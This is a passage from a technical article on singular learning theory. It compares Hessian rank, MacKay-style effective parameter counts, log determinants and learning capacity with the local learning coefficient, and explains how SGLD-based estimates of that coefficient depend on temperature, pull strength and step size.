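| (w₁−1)²(w₁²+w₂²)⁴ | the origin | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x², in three dimensions | the origin | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ | the origin | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The first two rows show an example from Lau and colleagues in which the posterior comes to favor an isolated minimum at the origin over a line of minima. Counting flat directions wrongly suggests that the line is more degenerate, because it has one and the origin has none. Treating the origin as an ordinary isolated minimum would give it a coefficient of 1, but the true value is 1/4. The rank of the Hessian orders the two minima correctly.

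In the other pair, counting flat directions correctly identifies the more degenerate loss, but comparing ranks does not. The quartic loss has rank 0, which suggests greater degeneracy, but each of its three directions adds 1/4 to the coefficient, for a total of 3/4. The quadratic loss has two flat directions that add nothing and one direction that adds 1/2, so its coefficient is lower and it is the more degenerate of the two.

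Minima with equal coefficients can also have Hessians of different rank. Muta and Imaizumi calculate coefficients for a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, whose task requires only one hidden neuron. At each of the three minima they study, the neuron in use contributes 12 squared terms to the loss. The spare neuron contributes a term that behaves like |p|²|q|², where p consists of nine combinations of its outgoing weights and q of two combinations of its incoming weights.

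If the spare neuron has outgoing weights but no incoming ones, the two coordinates of q must stay near zero. They add two squared terms to the loss, so the rank is 14 and λ is 7. If it has incoming weights but no outgoing ones, p adds nine squared terms, so the rank is 21 and λ is 10.5. If all its weights are zero, |p|²|q|² is of fourth order and adds nothing to the rank, which is 12. It still adds 1 to the coefficient, because most of the nearby low-loss volume has a nonzero p and a small q. So λ is 7, the same as for a neuron with only outgoing weights, even though the rank is lower.

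### How much the bounds narrow the range

For a network with d = 1,000 parameters and a Hessian of rank r = 100, the coefficient lies between 50 and 275. At r = 900 the range would be 450 to 475, and at r = 10 it would be 5 to 252.5. The upper bound is (1 + d/r)/2 times the lower bound, so the relative width of the range grows as more curvatures become zero.

The bounds are enough to determine which of two minima has the larger coefficient only if their ranks are far apart. Suppose one minimum of the 1,000-parameter network has rank 100. Its coefficient could be as high as 275, so we can be sure that another minimum has a larger coefficient only if that minimum's rank exceeds 550.

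Bushnaq argues that the Hessian can give a good idea of the size of λ, especially if few of its eigenvalues are zero. Neural networks tend not to meet that condition. According to *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), many studies report a small number of large eigenvalues and a vast majority that are zero.

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that the large group of eigenvalues near zero remains even when there are far more examples than parameters, and also in the population loss. Limited training data therefore doesn't fully explain these eigenvalues, although it does limit the rank. If a network with one output fits n examples exactly under squared error, the Hessian of the training loss has rank at most n, however many weights there are. In a highly symmetric version of a classification problem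 with 15 classes, Arjevani also finds global minima at which only 29 eigenvalues stay well away from zero.

Arjevani also examines where the exact zeros come from. Continuous symmetries of the weights, such as rescaling, always produce some of them, but in the settings the paper studies, these usually account for only a vanishing fraction of the zero-curvature directions. The other directions may be exactly flat and add nothing to λ, or the loss may rise along them at fourth order or higher. The Hessian can't be used to tell these cases apart, and for a network whose Hessian has low rank, these other directions account for most of the gap between the two bounds.

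### Numerical rank and the choice of a cutoff

So far r has been the exact rank. In practice, the d computed eigenvalues have rounding errors, and someone has to decide which of them count as zero. A large gap in the spectrum would make this easy, but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) finds that the eigenvalues of a trained model decay exponentially. Arjevani describes separate clusters, though in a regression problem some of them are close to zero but still positive.

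A made-up spectrum shows how much the cutoff matters. Suppose the Hessian's 1,000 eigenvalues are h_i = 10^(−i/100), so that they fall by a factor of ten every hundred places. All are positive, so the minimum is regular and λ is 500.

| Cutoff | Numerical rank | Implied range for λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 200 | 100 to 300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 400 | 200 to 350 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 800 | 400 to 450 |

The true value lies outside all three ranges. The theorem requires the exact rank, and a numerical rank that is too low invalidates the upper bound, while one that is too high invalidates the lower bound.

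No eigenvalue cutoff works for every choice of units either. If we express one weight in units a thousand times larger, the curvature along it grows by a factor of a million. This can change the number of eigenvalues above 10⁻⁴ but not the exact rank, because a smooth change of coordinates cannot make a zero curvature at a minimum nonzero.

Training rarely ends exactly at a minimum, so setting the cutoff to zero doesn't help, even with perfect arithmetic. For w₁²w₂⁴, the rank at the origin is 0 and λ is 1/4. At the nearby point (0.1, 0.1), the eigenvalues are about 0.0016 and −0.0002, so the rank is 2. Someone who mistook this point for the minimum and ignored the minus sign would conclude that the model is regular and that λ is 1.

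For ReLU networks, Arjevani shows that averaging the second derivatives that standard software computes for each example may not give the Hessian of the population loss, even with unlimited data. For example, the average of ReLU(x − w) over a standard normal x has a second derivative of about 0.4 at w = 0. But for each x, the function consists of two straight pieces, so the software returns zero almost every time. A direction can therefore look flat in the computed Hessian even though the population loss curves along it.

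Bushnaq suggests choosing a noise scale and counting as zero any eigenvalue too small to matter at that scale. This cutoff is reasonable for a fixed amount of data. For example, if the loss may rise by at most 10⁻⁶, a direction with curvature 10⁻⁸ permits steps of length 14, which for most weights makes it effectively flat. But the count depends on this tolerance, whereas λ(w*) is a limit in which every positive curvature eventually matters. The effective parameter counts discussed later replace the sharp cutoff with gradual weights and also depend on a scale.

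The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the largest squared eigenvalue, also avoids a cutoff. For the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, it is about 1.33 no matter how many there are, while the exact rank is the number of eigenvalues. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) treats it as a separate summary that cannot establish an exact rank. The stable rank is never larger than the exact rank, so half of it is still a lower bound for λ, though usually a very weak one.

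Muta and Imaizumi use the coefficient to choose the cutoff. Since the rank is at most 2λ(w*), any eigenvalue beyond the 2λ(w*) largest must be zero. They tested this on small networks with three inputs and one output, at weight settings that compute the zero function, and estimated λ(w*) by sampling. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the eigenvalues decayed too gradually to reveal the exact rank, but 2λ̂ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large ones. With ReLU, the results did not clearly support the bound, which Muta and Imaizumi attribute to the loss not being analytic. Even in the smooth case, the guarantee applies only to the exact coefficient, so if λ̂ is too low, the rule discards nonzero eigenvalues.

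## How the coefficient is estimated

Except in a few models with exact solutions, reported local learning coefficients are estimates, written λ̂. Researchers obtain them by sampling parameters near the trained weights and averaging their loss. The method starts from the local free energy F_n(B), which equals nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n plus smaller terms. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n would give the coefficient, but computing F_n(B) requires an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Lau and colleagues replace this integral with an average, which is much easier to approximate.

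They also replace the ball around w* with a Gaussian pull toward w*, because it is hard to keep a sampler inside a small ball. The sampler draws parameters from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

where γ is the strength of the pull and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. Let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the integral of the right-hand side. Differentiating with respect to β gives F′(β) = E[nL_n(w)], the average total training loss of the sampled parameters. Since β only ever multiplies n, the free energy expansion suggests that F(β) is roughly nβL_n(w*) + λ log(nβ), which has derivative nL_n(w*) + λ/β. Equating the two derivatives and solving for λ gives the estimator:

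λ̂ = nβ[E L_n(w) − L_n(w*)]

The standard choice is β = 1/log n, which makes the term λ/β equal to λ log n. This term grows with n and eventually exceeds the chance differences between the training and population losses. At β = 1, the term would stay constant as n grows, and those differences would be about as large. Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n the estimate is asymptotically unbiased for a bounded parameter space under the usual conditions of the theory. With a million examples, β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,000.

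Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) approximates the average by taking many small steps starting from w*. Each step combines a gradient computed on a random batch of examples, a pull toward w*, and random noise. The estimate uses the average loss along this path, usually after discarding the early steps, called the burn-in.

### Why the average recovers the exponent

Suppose there is a single weight, the excess loss is |w|^(2k), and the pull is too weak to matter. Let s = nβ|w|^(2k). The sampler's density at w is proportional to e^(−s). Since |w| is proportional to s^(1/(2k)), the density of s itself is proportional to

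s^(1/(2k) − 1) e^(−s)

This is a gamma distribution with mean 1/(2k), so λ̂ = 1/(2k) for any β. This matches the known values of 1/2 for quadratic growth and 1/4 for fourth-power growth. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change λ̂, because the sampled weights move closer to zero or farther away, which offsets the change. If the loss is a sum of such terms in separate directions, their contributions add, so the two-coin mixture, with loss θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

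The argument also works without separate directions. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the sampled excess loss has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε), whose mean is λ/(nβ). Dividing a reported λ̂ by nβ therefore gives the average excess loss of the sampled points. For λ̂ = 100 and nβ = 72,000, that average is about 0.0014.

### Checks against known values

In the first version of their paper, Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on models with two weights, whose output is the input times a product of powers of the weights, plus noise. The true function was zero, and each model had 1,000 data points. They compared SGLD with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a more careful method that uses the whole dataset at every step. The table gives the mean of ten runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

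| Excess loss, up to a constant | True λ | No-U-Turn Sampler | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁²w₂⁶ | 0.17 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.07) |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0.25 | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| w₂² | 0.50 | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.11) |
| w₁² | 0.50 | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.47 (0.13) |

All the averages are too low, and for w₁²w₂⁴ the SGLD average is a little over half the true value. The averages still separate the more degenerate losses from the quadratic ones. The estimator also correctly ranked the two kinds of minimum of (w₁−1)²(w₁²+w₂²)⁴, with a lower average over 500 runs at the origin than on the line w₁ = 1.

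For larger models, the main test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, because Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues, like *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, used random networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters and up to 40 hidden layers. They ran roughly 100 experiments at most sizes and 54 at the largest. In half the cases they reduced a weight matrix to a random lower rank, which varied the degeneracy. Each network generated its own dataset of 100,000 or a million examples, so its weights were a true global minimum. SGLD then ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and the estimate used only the last tenth of them.

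The estimates were close to the theoretical values over the whole range of sizes. They remained accurate when the researchers first trained a network by gradient descent and sampled around the weights it reached, as one has to do in practice. However, the formula gives the global coefficient, and the local coefficient at a randomly chosen global minimum may be higher, so an estimate above the formula's value could still be right. The researchers also tuned the sampler separately for each size range, using rules of thumb they had developed largely on deep linear networks.

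No such formula exists for deep nonlinear networks, so *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* instead compared SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and corrects its own numerical errors, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The two samplers gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is evidence that random batches add little error in a small network, but both samplers use the same formula for λ̂, so the comparison would not reveal an error in that formula. The paper says that accuracy on linear networks does not establish accuracy on nonlinear ones.

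*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removed the mismatch between local and global coefficients by using newer mathematical results to construct deep linear networks whose exact local coefficient is known at the chosen weights. These networks had up to 100 million parameters for weights at the most degenerate minima, but only up to about 10,000 for weights at more typical minima, where the exact calculation requires too much computation in larger networks.

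Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. All could get the average right at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like version, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because it fails in an obvious way when the steps are too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a wrong number that looks plausible. On attention heads of a small language model, where the true values are unknown, RMSProp-SGLD also gave consistent curves over training, while plain SGLD did not.

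### Settings that change the answer

Choosing the inverse temperature involves a trade-off. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, a larger nβ reduces bias by keeping the sampler closer to w*, but makes the estimate noisier because the sampler moves less. If nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into another basin. The paper recommends computing λ̂ at several temperatures, plotting it against 1/log(nβ), and extrapolating to 1/log(nβ) = 0.

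*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that many researchers don't use β = 1/log n, because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, with eight chains of 4,000 steps and a burn-in of 2,500. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 30 means that the loss during sampling was on average 1 higher than at w*, so the sampler was exploring far worse parameters.

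The strength of the pull, γ, also affects the estimate. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) derives an exact formula for the estimator's value on the loss u²v², whose true coefficient is 1/2. With nβ = 10,000 and w* at the origin, the formula gives 0.41 for γ = 1, 0.35 for γ = 10 and 0.18 for γ = 100. A strong pull keeps the sampler away from the outer parts of the u and v axes, where much of the low-loss volume lies. Lau and colleagues suggest γ values between 1 and 10 when a chain is not sampling well.

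For a large language model, no strength of pull may work well. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied the open language model Pythia-1B. At the standard pull, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples were effectively drawn from the Gaussian alone and carried almost no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues instead vary one attention head or layer component at a time and explicitly confine the samples to a region where the predictions hold.

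The theory behind the Gaussian pull is also incomplete. Lau and colleagues show that the free energy with the pull has its own coefficient in front of log n, and they conjecture that it equals λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave to future work. Some condition is necessary because a Gaussian is positive everywhere. If γ stays fixed while the data grow without limit, the Gaussian acts like an ordinary prior on the whole space, and the most degenerate of the best minima dominate, however far they are from w*. For w₁²w₂⁴ at (0, 1), the coefficient would be 1/4 instead of the local value of 1/2.

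A real chain is finite and may never travel that far. Hitchcock and Hoogland think the question of what determines the region a chain covers is central to explaining why the method works. They also note that Watanabe's theorem doesn't apply to their experiments, because the Gaussian doesn't confine the parameters to a bounded set. No one seems to have published a proof of the conjecture since.

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler doesn't spread out fully and λ̂ is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors push λ̂ up or make the chain diverge. Even a stable chain has some upward bias. For a quadratic loss in one dimension, Cai calculates 0.526 instead of 0.5 at one step size and 0.556 at twice that size. Chains that are too short also give low estimates. The loss along the chain should rise and then level off, and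 Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

### Weights that are not at a minimum

A true coefficient is never negative, but an estimate can be. It is negative whenever the sampled parameters have a lower average loss than w*, which typically happens when training has not reached a minimum. If the loss near w* is a plain slope with gradient g, the sampler drifts downhill until the pull stops it, and

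λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ

With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.001 gives an estimate of −100 if the loss has no curvature. If the loss also has curvature, the slope can lower the estimate without making it negative, and the error is harder to notice.

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) states that the estimate is positive because w* is a local minimum of the training loss. A positive estimate is guaranteed only if the sampler stays where w* has the lowest loss. Lau and colleagues warn that a chain can move into a region of lower loss even when it starts at a true local minimum, and they suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward w*. Each of these changes can introduce one of the other errors.

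Cai's June 2026 paper tests an estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which doesn't require the loss at w*. When the loss is measured in units of 1/(nβ), the gamma distribution above has a variance equal to its mean, so (nβ)² times the variance of the sampled loss also estimates λ. Subtracting the loss at w* would shift every sampled loss by the same constant and leave the variance unchanged. But evaluating the loss on random batches adds variance, which the factor (nβ)² magnifies. Cai evaluates the loss at each sampled parameter on several independent batches, estimates the added variance from the spread of the results, and subtracts it.

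In a test on u² and u²v² with artificial noise, the uncorrected variance gave 6.8 and 6.7, although both true coefficients are 0.5. The corrected version gave 0.58 and 0.43. Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to classify handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, the usual estimator averaged −3,161 and the corrected variance averaged 1,385. After 40 passes the averages were 253 and 180, and after 100 they were 373 and 228.

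When the loss is a plain slope, the variance method gives (nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is the same size as the usual estimator's error but positive, so the figure of 1,385 is not a better estimate of the coefficient at that early stage. Cai found that the late rise in the corrected variance disappeared when the linear part of the loss was removed, and so treats the result as a diagnostic that depends on the strength of the pull.

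### Comparing one network with another

The sampler's settings affect λ̂, and nobody knows the true value for a real network, so researchers mostly compare estimates with each other. Differences between networks can still be informative if the settings bias every estimate in a similar way. For image classifiers, Lau and colleagues chose the settings once for each set of experiments and used them for every training run and checkpoint. They removed the rare estimates that were negative or diverged.

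In an early experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights on handwritten digits, 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to find regions of low local free energy. The estimated coefficients were around 1,000 for both optimizers, but lower on average for entropy-SGD, as expected. That ordering was fairly robust to changes in γ and the chain length. The figure of 1,000 is much less well supported, because there is no independent check on it.

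Comparisons can still mislead if the bias depends on the solution. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, plain SGLD underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate minima and was accurate at typical ones, while RMSProp-SGLD and the Adam-like version overestimated it at typical minima. Either error can exaggerate the difference between a more degenerate solution and a less degenerate one, even when the estimates rank them correctly.

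## Effective parameter counts compared with the coefficient

Long before anyone estimated λ(w*), statisticians counted the parameters a model uses by giving each Hessian eigenvalue a weight between zero and one and adding up the weights. These effective parameter counts can be computed without a sampler. For a quadratic loss, λ̂ is exactly half of such a count, so any departure from that ratio comes from the loss not being quadratic.

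### Well-determined parameters

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, fits noisy data with a curve that is a weighted sum of fixed functions. The weights have a Gaussian prior centered on zero with precision α, which is one over its variance. Along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian, the total training loss has curvature nh_i and the prior adds α. The most probable position along that direction is the best-fitting one multiplied by nh_i/(nh_i + α). This factor is close to 1 where the data determine the answer and close to 0 where the prior does. Adding up the factors gives MacKay's number of well-determined parameters:

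Σ nh_i/(nh_i + α)

Many authors write the terms as h_i/(h_i + α), which is equivalent if h_i is the curvature of the total loss rather than the average loss.

MacKay used the effective parameter count to estimate the noise in the data. A fitted curve always absorbs some noise, so its errors are smaller than the true noise. The usual correction subtracts the number of parameters from the number of data points. MacKay showed that one should subtract the effective count instead, because only well-determined parameters absorb noise, and each absorbs about one unit.

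A direction with zero curvature adds nothing to MacKay's count, and any other direction adds less than 1. The count is therefore never larger than the rank of the Hessian, which is at most 2λ(w*), as Muta and Imaizumi point out. If we use the curvatures of the population loss, half of the count is a lower bound for the coefficient at every α.

### Effective dimensionality in deep networks

In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) applied the count to modern networks, under the name effective dimensionality, to explain double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, extra width added parameters but lowered both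 the test loss and the count.

The count had a correlation of 0.94 with the test loss among the networks with a training loss below 0.1, and 0.93 among convolutional networks of varying width and depth. The logarithm of the path norm, which combines the squared weights along every route from input to output, did about as well without using the Hessian, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. A sharpness measure based on random perturbations had correlations of −0.84 and −0.86, so it tended to be lower for networks with a higher test loss.

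For the ResNets, Maddox and colleagues computed only the 100 largest eigenvalues. Each adds less than 1 to the effective parameter count, so the count could not exceed 100 at any width. The experiment is good evidence that the largest eigenvalues vary with the test loss, but it doesn't measure how many parameters these networks use.

*Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) defines a similar count using the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. It considers the whole parameter space, and the scale depends on the number of examples. If the matrix has full rank, the count is of order d for large models with enough data.

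*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) considers a single trained minimum and proves that an effective dimension controls how much the predictions change on average when one training response is swapped for an independent copy. This dimension depends on the inverse of the Hessian of the regularized loss, so this Hessian must have no zero eigenvalues. Weight decay adds curvature to many flat directions, but not to all. For example, rotating the hexagon in the toy model of superposition changes neither the loss nor the size of the weights.

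### The estimator on a quadratic loss

Suppose the excess training loss near w* is ½ Σ h_i u_i², where u_i is the step along the i-th eigenvector. The sampler described in the previous section then draws from a density proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ) u_i²)

Each u_i is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ), so the average excess loss is ½ Σ h_i/(nβh_i + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives

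λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ)

At β = 1, this is half of MacKay's count with the prior precision α equal to γ, the strength of the pull. At other temperatures, it is half of the count with α = γ/β. For a million examples, γ = 1 and the standard temperature β = 1/ln n, α is about 13.8.

The table shows the weights for four curvatures when γ = 1.

| Curvature h_i | nβ = 100 | nβ = 10,000 | nβ = 1,000,000 |
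|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| λ̂, half the sum | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.99 |

All four curvatures are positive, so the minimum is regular and λ is 2, half the rank. At nβ = 100, λ̂ is only 1.25, because the pull confines the sampler more than the loss does in the flattest direction and about as much as the loss does in the next flattest.

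A direction gets a weight of one half when its curvature is γ/(nβ), so the result depends on that scale, as a numerical rank depends on its tolerance. The theoretical coefficient λ does not depend on such a scale. For the made-up spectrum h_i = 10^(−i/100) with 1,000 eigenvalues, λ is 500, but the formula gives about 200 at nβ = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in nβ then adds about 50 until nearly every direction counts.

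Not depending on a scale can be a disadvantage. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) uses the rank of the Hessian as the effective number of parameters in networks that learn from a teacher network. When the activation was the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, the Hessian at the optimum had full rank regardless of network size, so the rank equalled the parameter count. The theoretical coefficient would also add no information, since λ = d/2 at a minimum with a full-rank Hessian. A count at a fixed α could still separate strongly curved directions from weakly curved ones.

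### Directions that are not quadratic

A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ has zero curvature at w*, so it adds nothing to MacKay's count at any α, but it still adds 1/4 to λ(w*). Adding one such direction to the four in the table raises λ̂ at nβ = 100 from 1.25 to about 1.49, while half the count stays at 1.25.

Directions with small positive curvature have a similar problem. Suppose the loss in the flattest direction of the table is 0.00005u² + u⁴. The curvature is still 0.0001, so at nβ = 100 the direction adds 0.005 to half the effective parameter count. But it adds about 0.24 to λ̂, because the sampler moves far enough for the fourth-order term to dominate. Real networks are likely to show this effect because the sampler moves farthest where the curvature is weakest. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the sampler's displacement in such a direction would have a standard deviation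 of nearly 1/√γ. With γ = 1, this is a large change for most weights, and there is little reason to expect the quadratic approximation to hold that far out.

Maddox and colleagues tested how flat such directions are in a classifier with 2,181 parameters, trained on 1,000 points. They moved the weights by about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the space of the 500 least curved directions. The classifier's label for each point did not change. Moving the weights by only 0.1 within the three most curved directions changed the decision boundary substantially. The loss also looked constant on a random plane within the 2,000 least curved directions.

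A Hessian count seems to have missed little in this network, but neither labels nor a plot of the loss is sensitive enough to establish this. With 1,000 examples and the standard temperature, nβ is about 145, so if sampling raises the average loss by just 0.01, λ̂ increases by about 1.4.

### The log determinant

The logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, log det H, is the sum of log h_i and also serves as a measure of complexity. It appears in what MacKay calls the Occam factor, the fraction of the prior's volume that remains plausible after the data arrive. At a regular minimum, a Gaussian approximation to the posterior gives the local free energy

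F_n(B) ≈ nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constant

where the constant depends on d and on the prior density at w*. The determinant also sets the constant c in V(ε) ≈ cε^(d/2), since c is proportional to (det H)^(−1/2). Lau and colleagues describe the curvature constant as less significant than the exponent but able to distinguish minima. In a regular model the exponent is the same everywhere, so between two minima with equal loss and equal prior density, only the determinant can make the difference.

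At a degenerate minimum, at least one h_i is zero, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The approximation would then give the neighborhood infinite posterior mass. It fails because it treats the posterior as Gaussian in a direction without curvature. The correct expansion has λ(w*) log n in place of (d/2) log n. At a minimally singular minimum, leaving out the zero eigenvalues gives a usable determinant, but the expansion must then include the volume of the set of minima.

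For a fixed network, ½ log det H stays constant as n grows, while (d/2) log n increases without limit. But both terms are sums over d directions, so the constant term can still be large. For the made-up spectrum above, ½ log det H is −5,762 and (d/2) log n is 6,908 at a million examples, so the small curvatures would cancel most of the penalty. The approximation is also unreliable here, because the smallest curvature is 10⁻¹⁰ and a million examples hardly constrain that direction.

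Keeping the Gaussian prior in the calculation solves both problems. For a quadratic loss, the part of the penalty that depends on the curvatures becomes

½ Σ log(1 + nh_i/α)

This penalty is finite even if some curvatures are zero, because those directions add log 1 = 0. It grows with log n at a rate of ½ Σ nh_i/(nh_i + α), which is half of MacKay's count at the current amount of data. For a quadratic loss, this rate approaches λ(w*) as n goes to infinity.

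### Learning capacity

One can also measure such a rate from test losses, without computing any curvature. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat the number of examples as an inverse temperature. The derivative of the free energy with respect to n, which they call the average energy U, is approximately the expected loss on a new example. They define the learning capacity by analogy with heat capacity:

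C = −n² dU/dn

If the free energy is nL(w₀) + λ log n, then U is L(w₀) + λ/n and the heat capacity C is λ. In a regular model λ is d/2, so each parameter contributes one half to C, as each degree of freedom of an ideal gas does in natural units. For singular models, LaMont and Wiggins give C as half the learning coefficient, which is also λ because they define that coefficient as 2λ.

At a finite n, the learning capacity differs from λ̂ even for a quadratic loss. If we hold the average loss function fixed while n varies, C is n² times the variance of the sampled loss, which is the variance estimator from the previous section at β = 1. For a quadratic loss it squares each weight:

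C = ½ Σ (nh_i/(nh_i + α))²

With the four curvatures in the table, n = 100 and α = 1, this is 1.11 instead of 1.25.

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, estimated C for real networks. They trained 100 networks at each of roughly 15 training-set sizes, fitted a curve to the average test loss, and differentiated the curve. The table gives their estimates of C at the largest size.

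| Network | Data | Parameters | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| LSTM | Wikipedia text | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

All the values are below 2% of the parameter count, although the uncertainties for the handwritten digits are almost as large as the values. Chen and colleagues got much higher values when they used Langevin sampling instead of separately trained networks.

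Chen and colleagues argue that the learning capacity equals the learning coefficient in the limit of large n. Their estimate describes an architecture and a training procedure on a given dataset, not one setting of the weights, so it cannot show that one trained network is more degenerate than another trained in the same way.

The local learning coefficient was also compared with a Hessian count, the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that falls as n grows. The two were of the same order of magnitude. Their rank correlation was 0.99 for the fully connected network but only 0.2 for LeNet, which is not statistically significant. The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities tend to rise with the amount of data and would be correlated for that reason alone.

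No published work seems to compare a Hessian count directly with λ̂ on the same trained networks. The closest is Muta and Imaizumi's experiment with GELU and ReLU networks, described earlier. They constructed the networks' weights by hand, so the results may not carry over to trained networks.

### When the count is enough

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) say in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the theoretical basis for using the Hessian spectrum to determine effective dimension is weak. The formula for λ̂ on a quadratic loss provides a basis only if the loss is close to quadratic throughout the region the sampler would explore. Half the count at α = γ/β then gives the same number as λ̂ and avoids errors from step sizes and short chains.

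The sum must then include every eigenvalue down to well below γ/(nβ), which is about 0.000014 for a million examples and γ = 1. The 100 largest eigenvalues will rarely be enough for a large network. If the remaining eigenvalues are not negative, the sum over the largest 100 gives only a lower bound on the count. Maddox and colleagues also compare only networks with the same parametrization, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron can change the count without changing the function.

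Under these conditions, the count is a reasonable way to compare checkpoints or training runs of one architecture, especially if they differ mainly in strongly curved directions. It is a poor choice for studying neurons that have switched off, because their weights often affect the loss only at fourth order. In the linear network with a spare neuron, for example, two minima had the same coefficient but Hessians of different rank.

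The count is also unreliable if training stops before reaching a minimum. At the point (0.1, 0.1) on w₁²w₂⁴, one eigenvalue is about −0.0002, so the loss curves downward in that direction. With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, the formula still gives the direction a weight slightly above 1, as if the data had determined it well. The Gaussian behind the formula doesn't exist here, because nβh_i + γ is negative.

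If a network is small enough, one can compute both λ̂ and the effective parameter count at the same nβ and γ. If the weights are at a minimum and the sampler has settled, any gap between λ̂ and half the count comes from the non-quadratic parts of the loss. If the two agree, the Hessian was enough to account for λ̂ at that scale, but higher-order terms could still matter at another.

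## What a measured value means at realistic amounts of data

The theoretical coefficient λ(w*) is a limit as ε goes to zero, but a sampler works at a tolerance of about λ̂/(nβ). If the exponent of V(ε) is already close to its limit at that tolerance, λ̂ is close to λ(w*). Otherwise, more data or a different temperature will give a different value of λ̂.

Dmitry Vaintrob, who tightened Bushnaq's bound on the coefficient, thinks most networks are far from the limit. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026) makes the case with a small network to which the theory applies exactly. Vaintrob used the wrong value for the network's limit, and correcting it changes the numbers greatly.

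### A network that learns to output zero

The network has one input, 128 tanh neurons and no biases, so it computes f(x) = Σ a_j tanh(b_j x) with 256 parameters. The true function is zero and the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The network can reproduce this function exactly and its minima are highly degenerate, which favors the theory.

Up to a constant factor, the excess loss is the average of f(x)². Vaintrob splits this average using Hermite polynomials, which are polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated for normally distributed inputs. If each polynomial is scaled to have a mean square of 1, the average of f(x)² is Σ c_k², where c_k is the coefficient of the degree-k polynomial in f. Each degree is called a mode, and only odd modes occur because tanh is an odd function.

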